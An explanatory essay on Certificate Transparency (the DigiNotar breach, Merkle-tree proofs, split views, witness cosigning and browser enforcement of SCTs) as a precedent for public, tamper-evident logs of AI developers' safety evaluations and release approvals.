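# Certificate Transparency as a precedent for public logs of AI safety records

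## Certificates, AI safety records and why outsiders could not check either

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs for the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The organisations that issue certificates enter them in logs that anyone can read, and the major browsers refuse a certificate that comes without evidence of logging. The logs are append-only: an operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter one undetected. Google engineers Ben Laurie and Adam Langley proposed CT in 2011. According to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs some of the logs, the logs held more than 17 billion certificates by 2025.

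An AI safety log would apply the same idea to the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities and decide whether to release them, and the public mostly has to rely on the companies' own accounts of this process. A public, append-only log of the tests and decisions might change that. CT is a natural precedent because it dealt with a similar problem and has been running long enough to have a track record.

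### What a certificate does

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it encrypts the traffic, but encryption does not help if the machine at the other end belongs to an impostor. The browser also needs evidence that the encryption key it received belongs to the bank. A certificate provides that evidence by tying a domain name to a public key.

transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*, a guide from a project that documents such logs, explains how a site gets one. The site's owner generates two linked keys, keeps one private, and sends the public one to a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to issue certificates. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking for a random value in the domain's DNS records (the internet's address book). It then puts the domain name and the public key into a certificate and signs it. Browsers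 ship with a built-in list of trusted CAs, and a browser accepts a certificate if the chain of signatures on it leads back to a CA on that list.

The list's weakness is that any CA on it can vouch for any domain. A bank that buys its certificates from the most careful CA is still exposed to a sloppy one elsewhere, because the browser treats the two alike. Cloudflare calls the arrangement "a castle with 150 doors", and Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* put the number of trusted parties at several hundred. Before CT, a domain owner had no dependable way to find out that one of these CAs had issued a certificate in its name. Issuing a certificate without the owner's authority, or against the rules, is called misissuance.

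### DigiNotar

A break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, in the summer of 2011 prompted the creation of CT. Browsers everywhere trusted DigiNotar's certificates, and the Dutch government used them for official services. According to *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder got into DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June, reached the part of the network that held the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July.

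The investigators eventually identified 531 rogue certificates. The list in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), published that September, gives a fair idea of what the intruder was after. It includes 26 certificates covering every Google subdomain and 25 for the CIA's website, along with others for Skype, Facebook, Twitter, Mossad, the Tor anonymity network and Microsoft's update service.

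The attacker intercepted connections between users and Google, presented at least one of the forged Google certificates, and could read the traffic, including passwords. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 internet addresses affected by the attack, 95% of them in Iran. They call this a very rough guide to the number of people affected, since several users can share an address and some old browsers left no trace.

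DigiNotar knew about part of this long before its victims did. On 19 July its staff repaired a broken routine test, which then found certificates with no match in the company's office records. DigiNotar revoked the ones it found, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem, but it did not tell the browser vendors. The fraudulent Google certificate was not in its records. Browsers of the time could ask a CA whether a certificate was still valid, and Prins notes that the normal answer for a serial number not in the CA's records was "good".

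The attack was discovered almost by chance. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum about a warning from his Chrome browser. Google had built into Chrome a short list of acceptable certificates for some domains, including its own, a technique known as pinning. The forged certificate was not on the list, so Chrome warned him. There would probably have been no warning if he had used a browser without that list, or if the attacker had picked a site that Chrome did not pin.

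DigiNotar's internal records were not much use afterwards either. The CA software kept its log files on servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found evidence of tampering. They could learn from suspicious entries, but they could not treat a lack of such entries as evidence that nothing had happened, so the count of 531 fraudulent certificates is a minimum.

Outsiders also struggled to judge the damage. The Dutch government at first assured Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that the certificates DigiNotar issued for official services were unaffected, so Mozilla exempted them from its ban on DigiNotar certificates. The government then audited the company and withdrew the assurance. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* said it was dropping DigiNotar altogether because the company had failed to notify Mozilla, nobody could establish the scope of the breach, and real attacks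 were under way. The statement concluded, "The integrity of the SSL system cannot be maintained in secrecy." SSL is the older name for the encryption protocol behind secure websites. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also listed the failure to report first among the problems.

A break-in alone did not make browsers stop trusting a CA. In March 2011 an attacker used the account of a partner of Comodo, a much bigger CA, to obtain nine fraudulent certificates. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) records that an internal check at Comodo caught the attack almost at once. Comodo reported it straight away, and Mozilla continued to trust the company. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September. Its removal also hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. Laurie mentions that for a time the Dutch could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically.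 The Comodo case went better only because Comodo checked for problems and chose to report what it found, and nobody outside the company could have made it do either.

### The four roles in Certificate Transparency

Google already had pinning, which had just proved its worth. But *Certificate Transparency* (2011), the post on Langley's blog ImperialViolet that announced the plan, says that he and Laurie never saw pinning as a long-term solution. Pinning works for the handful of sites that a browser maker can list by hand, but the web has too many sites to list that way.

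Laurie and Langley (2011), in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*, set out the alternative less than three months after the forum post. They wanted to make it impossible, "or at least very difficult", for a CA to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. The system that grew out of their proposal has four roles:

- The CA issues certificates and submits them to public logs.
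- The log publishes every certificate it accepts, in a structure (a tree of hashes) that exposes later tampering.
- The monitor reads the log's entries and looks for certificates that should not be there, often on behalf of domain owners.
- The browser rejects certificates that lack proof of submission to a log.

If all four had been in place during the DigiNotar attack in 2011, browsers would have refused the forged Google certificate the intruder held on 10 July unless he logged it. Once it was logged, Google could have found it within a day or so. In the actual attack, that took seven weeks and an alert Gmail user. The intruder could also have tried to corrupt a log, which is harder and which the design has to handle separately.

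CT logs don't prevent a CA from issuing a bad certificate, but they let the people named in it detect the problem, as Laurie wrote in a later draft of the technical standard. Somebody still has to act on what is found.

### What AI companies record and what they publish

An AI developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do about the results. For example, it might promise to add extra safeguards before selling a model that could give serious help with cyberattacks. An evaluation run is one execution of a test on one version of a model. An approval is a recorded decision by a named role, such as a chief executive or a safety committee, to train a model, use it inside the company or release it. The public usually sees the outcome of this process in a system card, which is published with the model and summarises its tests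 and safeguards. California's AI law SB 53 uses the term transparency report for a similar document.

Suppose a developer gives a new model a hundred hacking tasks on Monday and it solves 30. On Thursday the team gives a slightly later version better tools, and it solves 55. The system card reports a single figure. A reader can't tell which run it came from, how many runs there were, who looked at the results before approving the release, or what that person concluded. The company may have good answers to these questions, but it keeps them on its own servers, as DigiNotar did with its log files.

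According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments of frontier AI, which the paper defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, rely on public information and public products. That material rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some developers let outside testers see more, but usually under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These developers can heavily influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

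The paper grades audits on a four-level scale by how much confidence an outsider can place in them. The best current audits reach the lowest level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. Several of its authors work at organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the conclusion that the world needs more auditing, but their description of what outsiders can't see is hard to dispute.

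They argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier AI, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to have deep access to private information, and they want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, which can do harm without reaching a customer. If they are right, a public log could only be part of the answer. But a log doesn't obviously compete with audits, and an auditor might find it useful to have a fixed list of runs to check against the company's files.

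### A certificate is the thing itself

In both fields, a trusted party makes consequential decisions that nobody else can see. Three questions from transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* help extend the comparison: who makes a claim, who believes it and who can verify it? A CA claims to have authority to issue a certificate for a domain. The browser believes the claim, and the domain owner can verify it because the owner knows which certificates it requested. An AI developer claims to have run the tests that its framework requires and to have found the results good enough for release. Customers and governments act on that claim. It's much less clear who can verify it, because no outsider starts out knowing what the true record should contain.

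A more basic difference is that a certificate log contains the certificate itself, with the domain name and key that a browser will rely on. If the certificate should not exist, its existence is enough to prove the wrong, as Laurie and Langley observed. A safety record instead describes a test that took place on a company's computers, perhaps months earlier. An entry stating that a model solved 30 out of 100 tasks would look the same if the model had actually solved 55.

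Omission is also a worse problem for AI. An attacker has to present a forged certificate to a browser for it to be of any use, and the browser can then require proof that it was logged. A developer never has to show anyone an embarrassing evaluation run, so there is no similar point at which someone can require that proof.

A log proves when a record entered it and that nobody has changed the record since, but not that the record is true. As transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." Even a logged lie commits the developer to a particular statement on a particular date, which an auditor, a court or a former employee can later compare with other evidence. DigiNotar's investigators had no record this reliable. For AI, such a comparison is possible only if the other evidence exists and someone has access to it.

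Several questions remain. How can a log expose deletions and alterations made by its own operator? CAs had to start logging certificates because browsers could reject them; does anyone have similar power over AI developers? What would an entry for an evaluation run or an approval need to contain, and how much of it could a company keep secret without making the entry useless? Who would read the entries, and how much of the checking could software do? If the log showed that a developer had broken its own rules, who could sanction that developer as Mozilla sanctioned DigiNotar?

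## How a Merkle-tree log exposes deletion and alteration

A log is of little use if whoever controls it can quietly edit it, as DigiNotar's intruder could. CT therefore has each log operator regularly publish a short value computed from everything in the log. A reader who keeps an old value can later check, with very little data, that the log still contains every entry it had then. The operator can still change or delete an old entry on its own machines, but the check will then fail.

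### Hashes and the tree

The short value is a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. CT logs use SHA-256, whose output is 32 bytes long. The same input always gives the same output, and changing a single bit of the input gives an output that looks unrelated to the old one. Two different inputs could share a hash, since there are only 2^256 possible outputs, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair, or to construct an input that produces a given hash.

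A Merkle tree lets readers check a log for tampering without downloading all of it. Publishing one hash of the entire log would also expose tampering, but readers would need the whole log to check anything. In a Merkle tree, each entry has its own hash at the bottom, neighbouring hashes combine in pairs, and the pairing repeats until one hash, the root, remains at the top.

The first CT standard, RFC 6962, by Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), defines the hashes like this:

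```
leaf = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)
node = SHA-256(0x01 || left || right)
```

The sign || means that one string of bytes follows another, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the successor standard, keeps this construction but lets each log's operator choose the hash function. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left side of the tree takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the right side takes the rest. For example, a log of six entries splits into four and two. The number of entries therefore fixes the shape of the tree, and the operator cannot rearrange it.

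The two prefixes stop an operator from passing off part of the tree as an entry. Without them, the root of a two-entry log would be SHA-256(leaf1 || leaf2), and a log whose only entry was those same 64 bytes would have the same root. The operator could sign that root once and later claim that either log was the real one. With the prefixes, the single entry is hashed with a zero in front and the pair with a one in front, so the roots differ.

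### Proving that an entry is in the log

In an example log with eight entries, e1 to e8, the third records an evaluation run in which a model solved 55 of 100 hacking tasks.

```
                     R8
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
      h12     h34          h56     h78
     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4       h5  h6  h7  h8
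    |   |   |   |        |   |   |   |
    e1  e2  e3  e4       e5  e6  e7  e8
```

An auditor has the third entry and the root R8, and wants to know whether the entry is really in the log. The operator sends three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor works up the tree, writing H for SHA-256:

```
h3    = H(0x00 || e3)
h34   = H(0x01 || h3 || h4)
h1234 = H(0x01 || h12 || h34)
root  = H(0x01 || h1234 || h5678)
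```

If the result equals R8, the entry is in the log. This is an inclusion proof, and for it the auditor needs only three hashes that summarise the other seven entries, not the entries themselves. If the operator had supplied a version of e3 that reads 30 instead of 55, h3 and every hash above it would change, and the result would not equal R8. To make the false version pass, the operator would have to find substitute hashes that still produce R8, which means breaking SHA-256.

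### Proving that no old entry has changed

An inclusion proof covers one entry. A reader who looked at the log when it had six entries may also want to know that all six are still there, unchanged and in the same order. The six-entry root was

```
R6 = H(0x01 || h1234 || h56)
```

and the reader kept it. The operator now sends h56, h78 and h1234, and the reader uses them to compute two roots:

```
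old root = H(0x01 || h1234 || h56)
h5678    = H(0x01 || h56 || h78)
new root = H(0x01 || h1234 || h5678)
```

The old root has to equal the R6 that the reader kept, and the new root has to equal the R8 that the operator now publishes. This is a consistency proof. It works because both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, so the first six entries in R8 are the same as they were in R6.

Suppose the operator later changes the third entry from 55 to 30. That changes h3, h34, h1234 and the root, so the operator publishes a new eight-entry root that fits the edited log. If the operator sends the reader the new h1234, the first calculation no longer gives R6. If it sends the old h1234, the first calculation still gives R6, but the last doesn't match the newly published root. Deleting the third entry or inserting one before it fails in the same way, because every later entry shifts by one place.

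The operator could also leave all the hashes alone and hand out the edited text when somebody asks for entry three. Both calculations above would still succeed, since neither uses the text of an old entry. But anybody who downloads the entries and rebuilds the tree will get the wrong root, so somebody has to do that from time to time to catch such edits.

### What the proofs cost

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold and adds one hash to an inclusion proof, so the length of a proof grows with log2 of the number of entries. If all 17 billion certificates in the CT logs were in a single tree, a proof would need about 34 hashes, because 2^34 is 17.2 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 1,088 bytes. A consistency proof can take one hash more. Real logs are much smaller, because the certificates are spread over many of them.

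The tree is poorly suited to searching. It can prove that a particular certificate is present, but a bank that wants every certificate issued in its name has to go through all the entries. transparency.dev warns that a log operator's search service could leave out a bad result without the searcher being able to tell. Engineers are working on add-on indexes that would prove a search complete. This limitation is a nuisance at the scale of CT, but it would hardly matter for a log small enough to download quickly.

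### Signed tree heads

An old root is good evidence only if the operator can't disown it, so operators sign their roots. A signed tree head contains the number of entries, the root, the time and the operator's signature. When a check fails, the reader can use the signature to prove that the operator issued a tree head that doesn't match its log.

The signature also protects an honest operator. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of transparency systems built on logs, lists "non-frameability" among CT's proven properties, meaning that nobody can fabricate evidence of misbehaviour against an operator that behaved properly. That might appeal to a developer worried about false accusations.

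RFC 9162 describes how a monitor uses the tree heads. On its first visit, the monitor fetches the latest head, checks the signature, downloads every entry, rebuilds the tree and compares its root with the one in the head. After that, it needs only the new entries and a consistency proof linking the latest head to the previous one.

This routine can detect a single changed bit, as DigiCert, a large CA that also runs logs, discovered in 2021. Ayer's monitoring program, Cert Spotter, downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log and computed a different root from the one DigiCert had signed (Ayer, 2021, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*). He traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. DigiCert said that the entry had "shifted one bit" before DigiCert signed the tree head. Ayer then tried flipping each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn, and found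 one flip that produced a hash matching the tree.

DigiCert couldn't repair the log, because that would have required either an entry that produced the damaged hash, which nobody can compute, or a second signed head for a log of the same size, which is what a cheating operator would issue. Three weeks later, Chrome stopped counting the log as current. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, stressed that there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, and that a hardware error or a cosmic ray can flip a bit. Web users noticed nothing, because browsers already required certificates to carry promises from more than one log.

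Missing data can also be detected. In July 2025 Cloudflare withdrew its application for Chrome to accept a new family of logs, after someone found that one log was missing some of its data. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, credited Chrome's team with the discovery, but a member of that team replied that the credit belonged to Ayer.

### Split views

All of this assumes that everyone sees the same tree. A dishonest operator could keep a second tree that replaces the public tree's harmless eighth entry with a forged certificate for a bank. The operator would show this second tree only to the person it wants to deceive. This is called a split view.

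The victim's browser could ask for an inclusion proof and get a valid one, because the forged certificate is in the tree behind the root that the browser received. The bank's monitor could also get a valid consistency proof, because the public tree has only grown. *CertLedger* (2018), which proposes a blockchain-based alternative to CT, makes the same point about the existing design. A proof relates an entry or an old root to the root the reader has, so the reader can't use it to find out which root other people have. The operator of an AI safety log could likewise show a regulator the run with 55 solved tasks and show everybody else a run with 30.

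RFC 6962 called the logs "untrusted" and said that readers could efficiently catch a split view by comparing roots. The later standard, RFC 9162, is more cautious. It uses the same mathematics but says that each log must be treated as a trusted third party, because practical ways for readers to compare roots are still under development.

Comparing two signed tree heads is easy. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) describes the possible cases when two parties each hold one. If the heads cover the same number of entries, their roots should be identical, and if they aren't, the two signatures prove the inconsistency to anyone. If the numbers differ, the parties ask the operator for a consistency proof, which it can't produce if it has altered or deleted entries covered by the smaller head. A party with a full copy of the log doesn't need to ask,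 since it can compute what the root should have been at either size.

Logs have produced conflicting heads in practice. In 2016, the operator of the Izenpe log turned out to have used the same signing key for its real log and a test log. Ayer (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, argued that Chrome had to treat this as a violation even if it was accidental. He wrote that CT would be worthless if an operator could excuse a conflicting head by saying it came from another log. Chrome agreed, and Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, announced that the log's promises would stop counting at the end of that month. Ayer later reported inconsistent heads from a Venafi log (*Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, 2017) and a Trust Asia log (*Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, 2020).

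I would not take too much comfort from these catches.

 

An outside monitor could detect the conflicting heads because the operators did not try to hide them. But an operator attacking one person would show the second tree only to that person.

### Getting readers to compare

The obvious remedy is for readers to share tree heads with each other, which engineers call gossip, but it has rarely been deployed. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) repeated an earlier finding that there was "next to no deployment in the wild", and attributed this to privacy, disagreement over threats and practical difficulties. Privacy is a serious obstacle for browsers because asking a log about a particular certificate reveals which site the user is visiting. Even tree heads can identify people if an operator signs a slightly different one for each reader, which is why RFC 9162 limits how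 often an operator may sign.

Browser makers and a few outside monitors do much of the checking in CT today. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a Google system that checks logs for inclusion and consistency in near real time, with engineers on rotation who aim to respond within a day. This monitoring gives log operators a good reason to follow the rules, but it doesn't let an individual browser confirm that its tree is the one Google saw.

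A more promising remedy is to have independent witnesses sign the tree heads as well. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) tried this as an extension to Google's CT log server. The witnesses could check the server's behaviour and withhold their signatures if something was wrong. Browsers of the time would have gained little, because they checked only the log's signed promise to include a certificate, not its tree heads.

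*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) describes a simpler design in which witnesses don't need to talk to each other. Each witness remembers the last head it signed for each log. To get a new head signed, the operator sends the witness a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the proof is valid. Readers refuse any head without enough witness signatures. This can prevent a split view, whereas gossip only detects one afterwards.

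The number of signatures required matters because two honest witnesses could unknowingly sign different versions of a log, even though each signs only one. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* gives the example of readers who accept any three signatures out of ten. The operator could show one tree to three witnesses and another tree to three others. To rule this out, monitors need to see signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any group of eight must include at least one witness from any group of three.

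Valsorda's service, which lets people look up encryption keys by email address, requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two pairs of witnesses share a member, so this is safe if all three are honest. But one witness belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also runs the service. A dishonest Geomys could have its witness sign two conflicting trees and get a different honest witness to sign each, so each tree would have two valid signatures. This matters little in a demonstration, but an AI developer that ran its own log and supplied one of its three witnesses would create the same weakness.

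Witnesses are in use, mostly outside CT. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that an early witness network covered several logs, including those for Go software packages and Android system files. It also reports that custodians around the world hold 15 dedicated witness devices, though a single Google team, TrustFabric, operates the network and stakes its reputation on it. Valsorda found a handful of public witnesses willing to sign for his log. Sigsum, a free system for logging signed checksums, has witnesses built in (Rudberg 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). The method works, but there are still few independent witnesses.

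### A hash chain in the company's own hands

A developer could keep a simpler log, called a hash chain, on its own servers. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so changing one record breaks every link after it. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that does this for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The package records each tool call, data access and approval as one line in a file.

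A company that keeps such a chain can delete or alter a record and then recompute the links, which takes a computer a moment for a few thousand records. The article acknowledges that the company could delete an embarrassing day this way, but wrongly says the chain proves that nobody altered a record after it was written. The chain reveals tampering only to someone outside the company who kept an earlier head, meaning the hash of the latest record at the time. Kuan's remedy is an outside witness that periodically stores the head and the number of records.

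A Merkle tree on a company's own servers would have the same weakness, but outsiders can check it with less work. To show that an early record belongs to a chain of 10,000, the company has to supply material for every later link, which could mean thousands of hashes. With a tree, it has to supply at most 14. To confirm that a chain has only grown, a witness has to follow every link added since its last visit, while a tree's operator can send it one short proof. For a modest log with one or two witnesses, a chain with regularly published heads would work nearly as well.

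### What carries over to AI records

The tree can hash any bytes, whether they encode a certificate, an evaluation run or an approval. RFC 9162 describes CT as a general mechanism for logging "any form of binary data", provided the log has a rule for what it accepts. CT logs accept only certificates that lead back to a known CA, because otherwise anyone could flood them with junk. An AI safety log could accept only records signed by a registered developer.

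A log of 10,000 two-kilobyte records would total only 20 megabytes, and an inclusion proof would take 448 bytes. Any journalist or academic could download the whole log and rebuild the tree on a laptop, which would also solve the search problem. Valsorda added a log to his service, with witnesses and some privacy protection, in under 500 lines of code.

An AI developer might well want to run its own log, as some CAs do. The proofs would work just as well, but outside witnesses would be essential because the party with the most to hide would also sign the tree heads.

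Errors would also be as hard to correct in a log of AI records as they are in a certificate log. A developer that published a dangerous technical detail by mistake could not remove it without breaking the tree, which is one reason to log only a hash of sensitive material and keep the material elsewhere. A single flipped bit could end the log, as it did for Yeti 2022, so it would be sensible to enter each record in at least two logs with different operators.

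## How browsers made logging compulsory

A Merkle tree can show that nobody has removed a certificate from a log, but it can't reveal certificates that a CA never submitted. In the CT standard, Laurie and colleagues wrote that they intended browsers to eventually refuse certificates that were not in a log, "effectively forcing CAs to add all issued certificates to the logs". The major browser vendors phased in this requirement between 2015 and 2025.

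### From request to browser check

Suppose a bank orders a certificate for its website. Once the CA has checked that the bank controls the domain, it is ready to sign. But the browser will check the certificate for evidence of logging, and the CA can't add that evidence after signing without breaking the signature. The CA therefore needs the evidence before it signs, but the log can't supply it until it has received the certificate.

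The way out is a precertificate, a signed preview of the certificate that no browser will accept. Issuance then goes like this:

1. The CA signs a precertificate with the same domain names, key and dates as the planned certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA submits the precertificate to two or more logs.
3. Each log checks that the precertificate leads back to a CA it recognises. It then returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which identifies the log, gives the time, and carries the log's signature over the contents of the planned certificate.
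4. The CA replaces the marker with the SCTs, signs the final certificate and sends it to the bank.
5. When a customer visits the bank's site, the browser checks the SCTs against its list of recognised logs and their public keys. If there are enough valid ones, the page loads.

RFC 6962, the first CT standard, treats a signed precertificate as a binding statement of intent to issue the final certificate. Signing one without the domain owner's authority therefore counts as misissuance, even if the CA never issues the final certificate. Without this rule, a CA could dismiss any problematic precertificate in a log by claiming that it had decided not to issue the certificate.

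The browser doesn't contact a log during step 5. If the SCTs are missing or inadequate, Chrome blocks the page with a full-page warning, according to *Certificate Transparency*, documentation from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The documentation also says that nearly every CA embeds SCTs in its certificates, so site owners normally don't have to do anything. A web server can also send SCTs separately when a browser connects, but the Chromium project discourages this for most sites because the owner would have to keep up with changes to the list of trusted logs.

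### A promise that a log can break

An SCT is weaker than an inclusion proof because, under the original design, a log could return an SCT immediately and add the certificate to its tree later, within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay, usually 24 hours. Aas (2025) of Let's Encrypt, a free CA that also runs logs, explains in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that the alternative was to slow down certificate issuance. Aas also reports that important logs have missed the deadline several times.

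A dishonest log is more worrying than a slow one. An attacker who controlled a certificate authority and enough logs could obtain signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) for a forged bank certificate and keep the certificate out of every log's tree. The browser would accept the certificate because the signatures are real, and the bank's monitor would not find it. The attacker wouldn't need the second tree that a split view requires.

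Browser makers know about this weakness. In *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, Keeler (2025) said Firefox verifies SCTs simply as counter-signatures, without "the complicated Merkle tree stuff". When asked about a former Mozilla colleague's earlier critique, Keeler did not fundamentally disagree that CT is complicated for the fairly weak security it provides in practice, but still considered it useful.

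SCT auditing checks whether logs have added the certificates for which they issued SCTs. Chrome introduced it in March 2021, according to *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022). Some Chrome users have agreed to share security data with Google, and their browsers send it a small sample of the certificates and SCTs they encounter. Google looks for these certificates in its own copies of the logs. If a certificate is still missing after the merge delay, the SCT is signed evidence that the log failed to add it in time. Acer lists SCT auditing as one source of the log incidents that Chrome's engineers investigate.

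A random sample would probably miss a forged certificate used once against one person, but would be much more likely to detect an attack on hundreds of thousands of connections, like the one in Iran in 2011.

Pierre Barre, who wrote his own log software, suggested in a reply to Keeler that logs could also check each other. A log that receives a certificate carrying SCTs from two other logs can look for the certificate in their trees. An attacker would then have to keep a forged certificate away from every honest log, including those that never issued an SCT for it, because anyone who found it could submit it.

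### What each browser requires

The rules of the main browser vendors have become very similar. The table shows what they require of SCTs embedded in a certificate.

| | Chrome | Apple | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCTs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SCTs for a longer-lived certificate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate log operators needed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Whose list of logs applies | Google's | Apple's | Google's, but Mozilla can disqualify a log |
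| Checking stops if the list has not been updated for | 70 days | 60 days | 70 days |

The Chrome column comes from Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*. Apple's SCT numbers come from Clint Wilson's *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (2021) and apply to certificates issued from 21 April 2021. Mozilla's come from Ben Wilson's *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (2025). Each vendor requires at least one SCT from a log it still accepts at the time of the check. The other SCTs may come from logs it has since retired.

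Because browsers require several SCTs, a forger has to corrupt two separate organisations, and a log can fail, as Yeti 2022 did, without taking websites down.

As the last row of the table shows, browsers deliberately stop checking SCTs once their log list is too old. An old list lacks newer logs, so the browser would otherwise reject good certificates that rely on them. Apple's limit is 60 days, according to Bailey Basile's reply to Tong (2026) in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy*. With a fixed limit, CAs know when they can safely start using a new log. However, a browser nobody has updated for months will accept an unlogged certificate.

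The rules apply only to CAs that browsers trust by default. A company that runs a private CA for its own machines doesn't have to log anything, and administrators can switch off the check for internal sites on devices they manage.

### The staged rollout

Google started with extended-validation (EV) certificates, for which the CA also checks the buyer's legal identity. From 1 January 2015, Chrome stopped giving special EV treatment to certificates that CAs had not properly logged. The sites still worked and visitors saw no warning, so the buyer lost only the prestige it had paid extra for. Starting with EV certificates let CAs set up their logging systems on a small part of their business. The PKI Consortium, an industry group, wrote in *Google Certificate Transparency (CT) to Expand to All Certificates Types* (2016) that CAs had spent those years preparing for a rule covering all certificates,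 and it welcomed Google's decision to introduce one.

In 2016, Google ordered one CA, Symantec, to log its certificates. That October, Sleevi (2016), in *Announcement*, said Chrome would expect logging for all publicly trusted website certificates issued from October 2017. Google asked for specific objections. Six months later, Sleevi (2017), in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, changed the timetable "in order to better support other browsers". The SSL Store's *Chrome Delays Certificate Transparency Requirement to 2018* (2017) adds that Google had just learned, at a two-day conference it held with CAs, log operators and others, that the industry needed more time. In February 2018, O'Brien (2018), in *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*, reported that Google had sent timelines and technical details to every CA in the database that browser vendors share.

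The final rule covered certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Chrome began enforcing it with version 68 on 24 July, according to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, a US government notice that warned agencies about errors on federal intranet sites. Google exempted older certificates, so no site suddenly stopped working, and the exempt group shrank as those certificates expired.

Apple applied the same approach to certificates issued after 15 October 2018, and DigiCert (2018) noted that Apple took its first list of logs from Chrome. Mozilla began enforcement much later, with Firefox 135 for desktop computers on 4 February 2025. Its *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2025) announced enforcement on Android phones on 11 November, though an unconfirmed bug report filed that month, *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent*, described the new Android version loading a test site that sent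 no SCTs. By 2025, site owners had almost nothing left to do, because a site that worked in Chrome and Safari would normally work in Firefox too.

The stages mattered because a browser that blocks too many working websites will lose users to one that doesn't. If Chrome had blocked every unlogged certificate in 2015, it would have relied on a few young logs and on CAs with little experience using them. Google made the penalty severe only after the CAs had practised logging, and other browser vendors joined when most of the risk was gone.

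CAs still made mistakes. SSLMate, the company behind Ayer's Cert Spotter, keeps a list of notable ones. In March 2023, for example, CAs issued more than 150,000 certificates with invalid SCTs, and both Safari and Chrome rejected them. In April 2021, two days after Apple's stricter rule took effect, GlobalSign learned that it had issued some long-lived certificates with two SCTs instead of three. GlobalSign's *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* records that connections to those sites failed on Apple devices. Google caused a similar problem in May 2022, when Chrome retired some logs too early and visitors to some sites got error pages.

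In these cases, browsers imposed the penalty without an investigation or a hearing. When GoDaddy submitted certificates to the wrong logs in May 2025, SSLMate observed that this was a technical problem, not a policy violation, so GoDaddy didn't have to publish an incident report. But Safari was already rejecting the certificates, and GoDaddy began replacing them.

### Who decides which logs count

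An SCT counts only if the browser recognises the log that signed it, so browser vendors govern both the logs and the CAs.

Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* describes how a log gets onto Chrome's list. A new operator opens a ticket on the Chromium project's issue tracker, gives contact details, and asserts that it is independent of all existing operators. Before admitting the log, Google checks that it is reliably available, only ever grows, and looks the same from every point of view. The log must also accept test certificates from Google so that Google can measure how long they take to be included. Each new log covers only certificates that expire within a set range of dates, which stops it from growing forever.

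The tests continue after admission. Acer gives the standard as 99% availability and 100% correctness. A log may occasionally be offline, but it may never give an invalid proof or exceed its merge delay. Apple also requires 99% uptime and forbids a log from presenting conflicting trees. It waits at least 74 days after admitting a log before treating it as fully usable, by which time any Apple device without a record of the log should have stopped checking SCTs.

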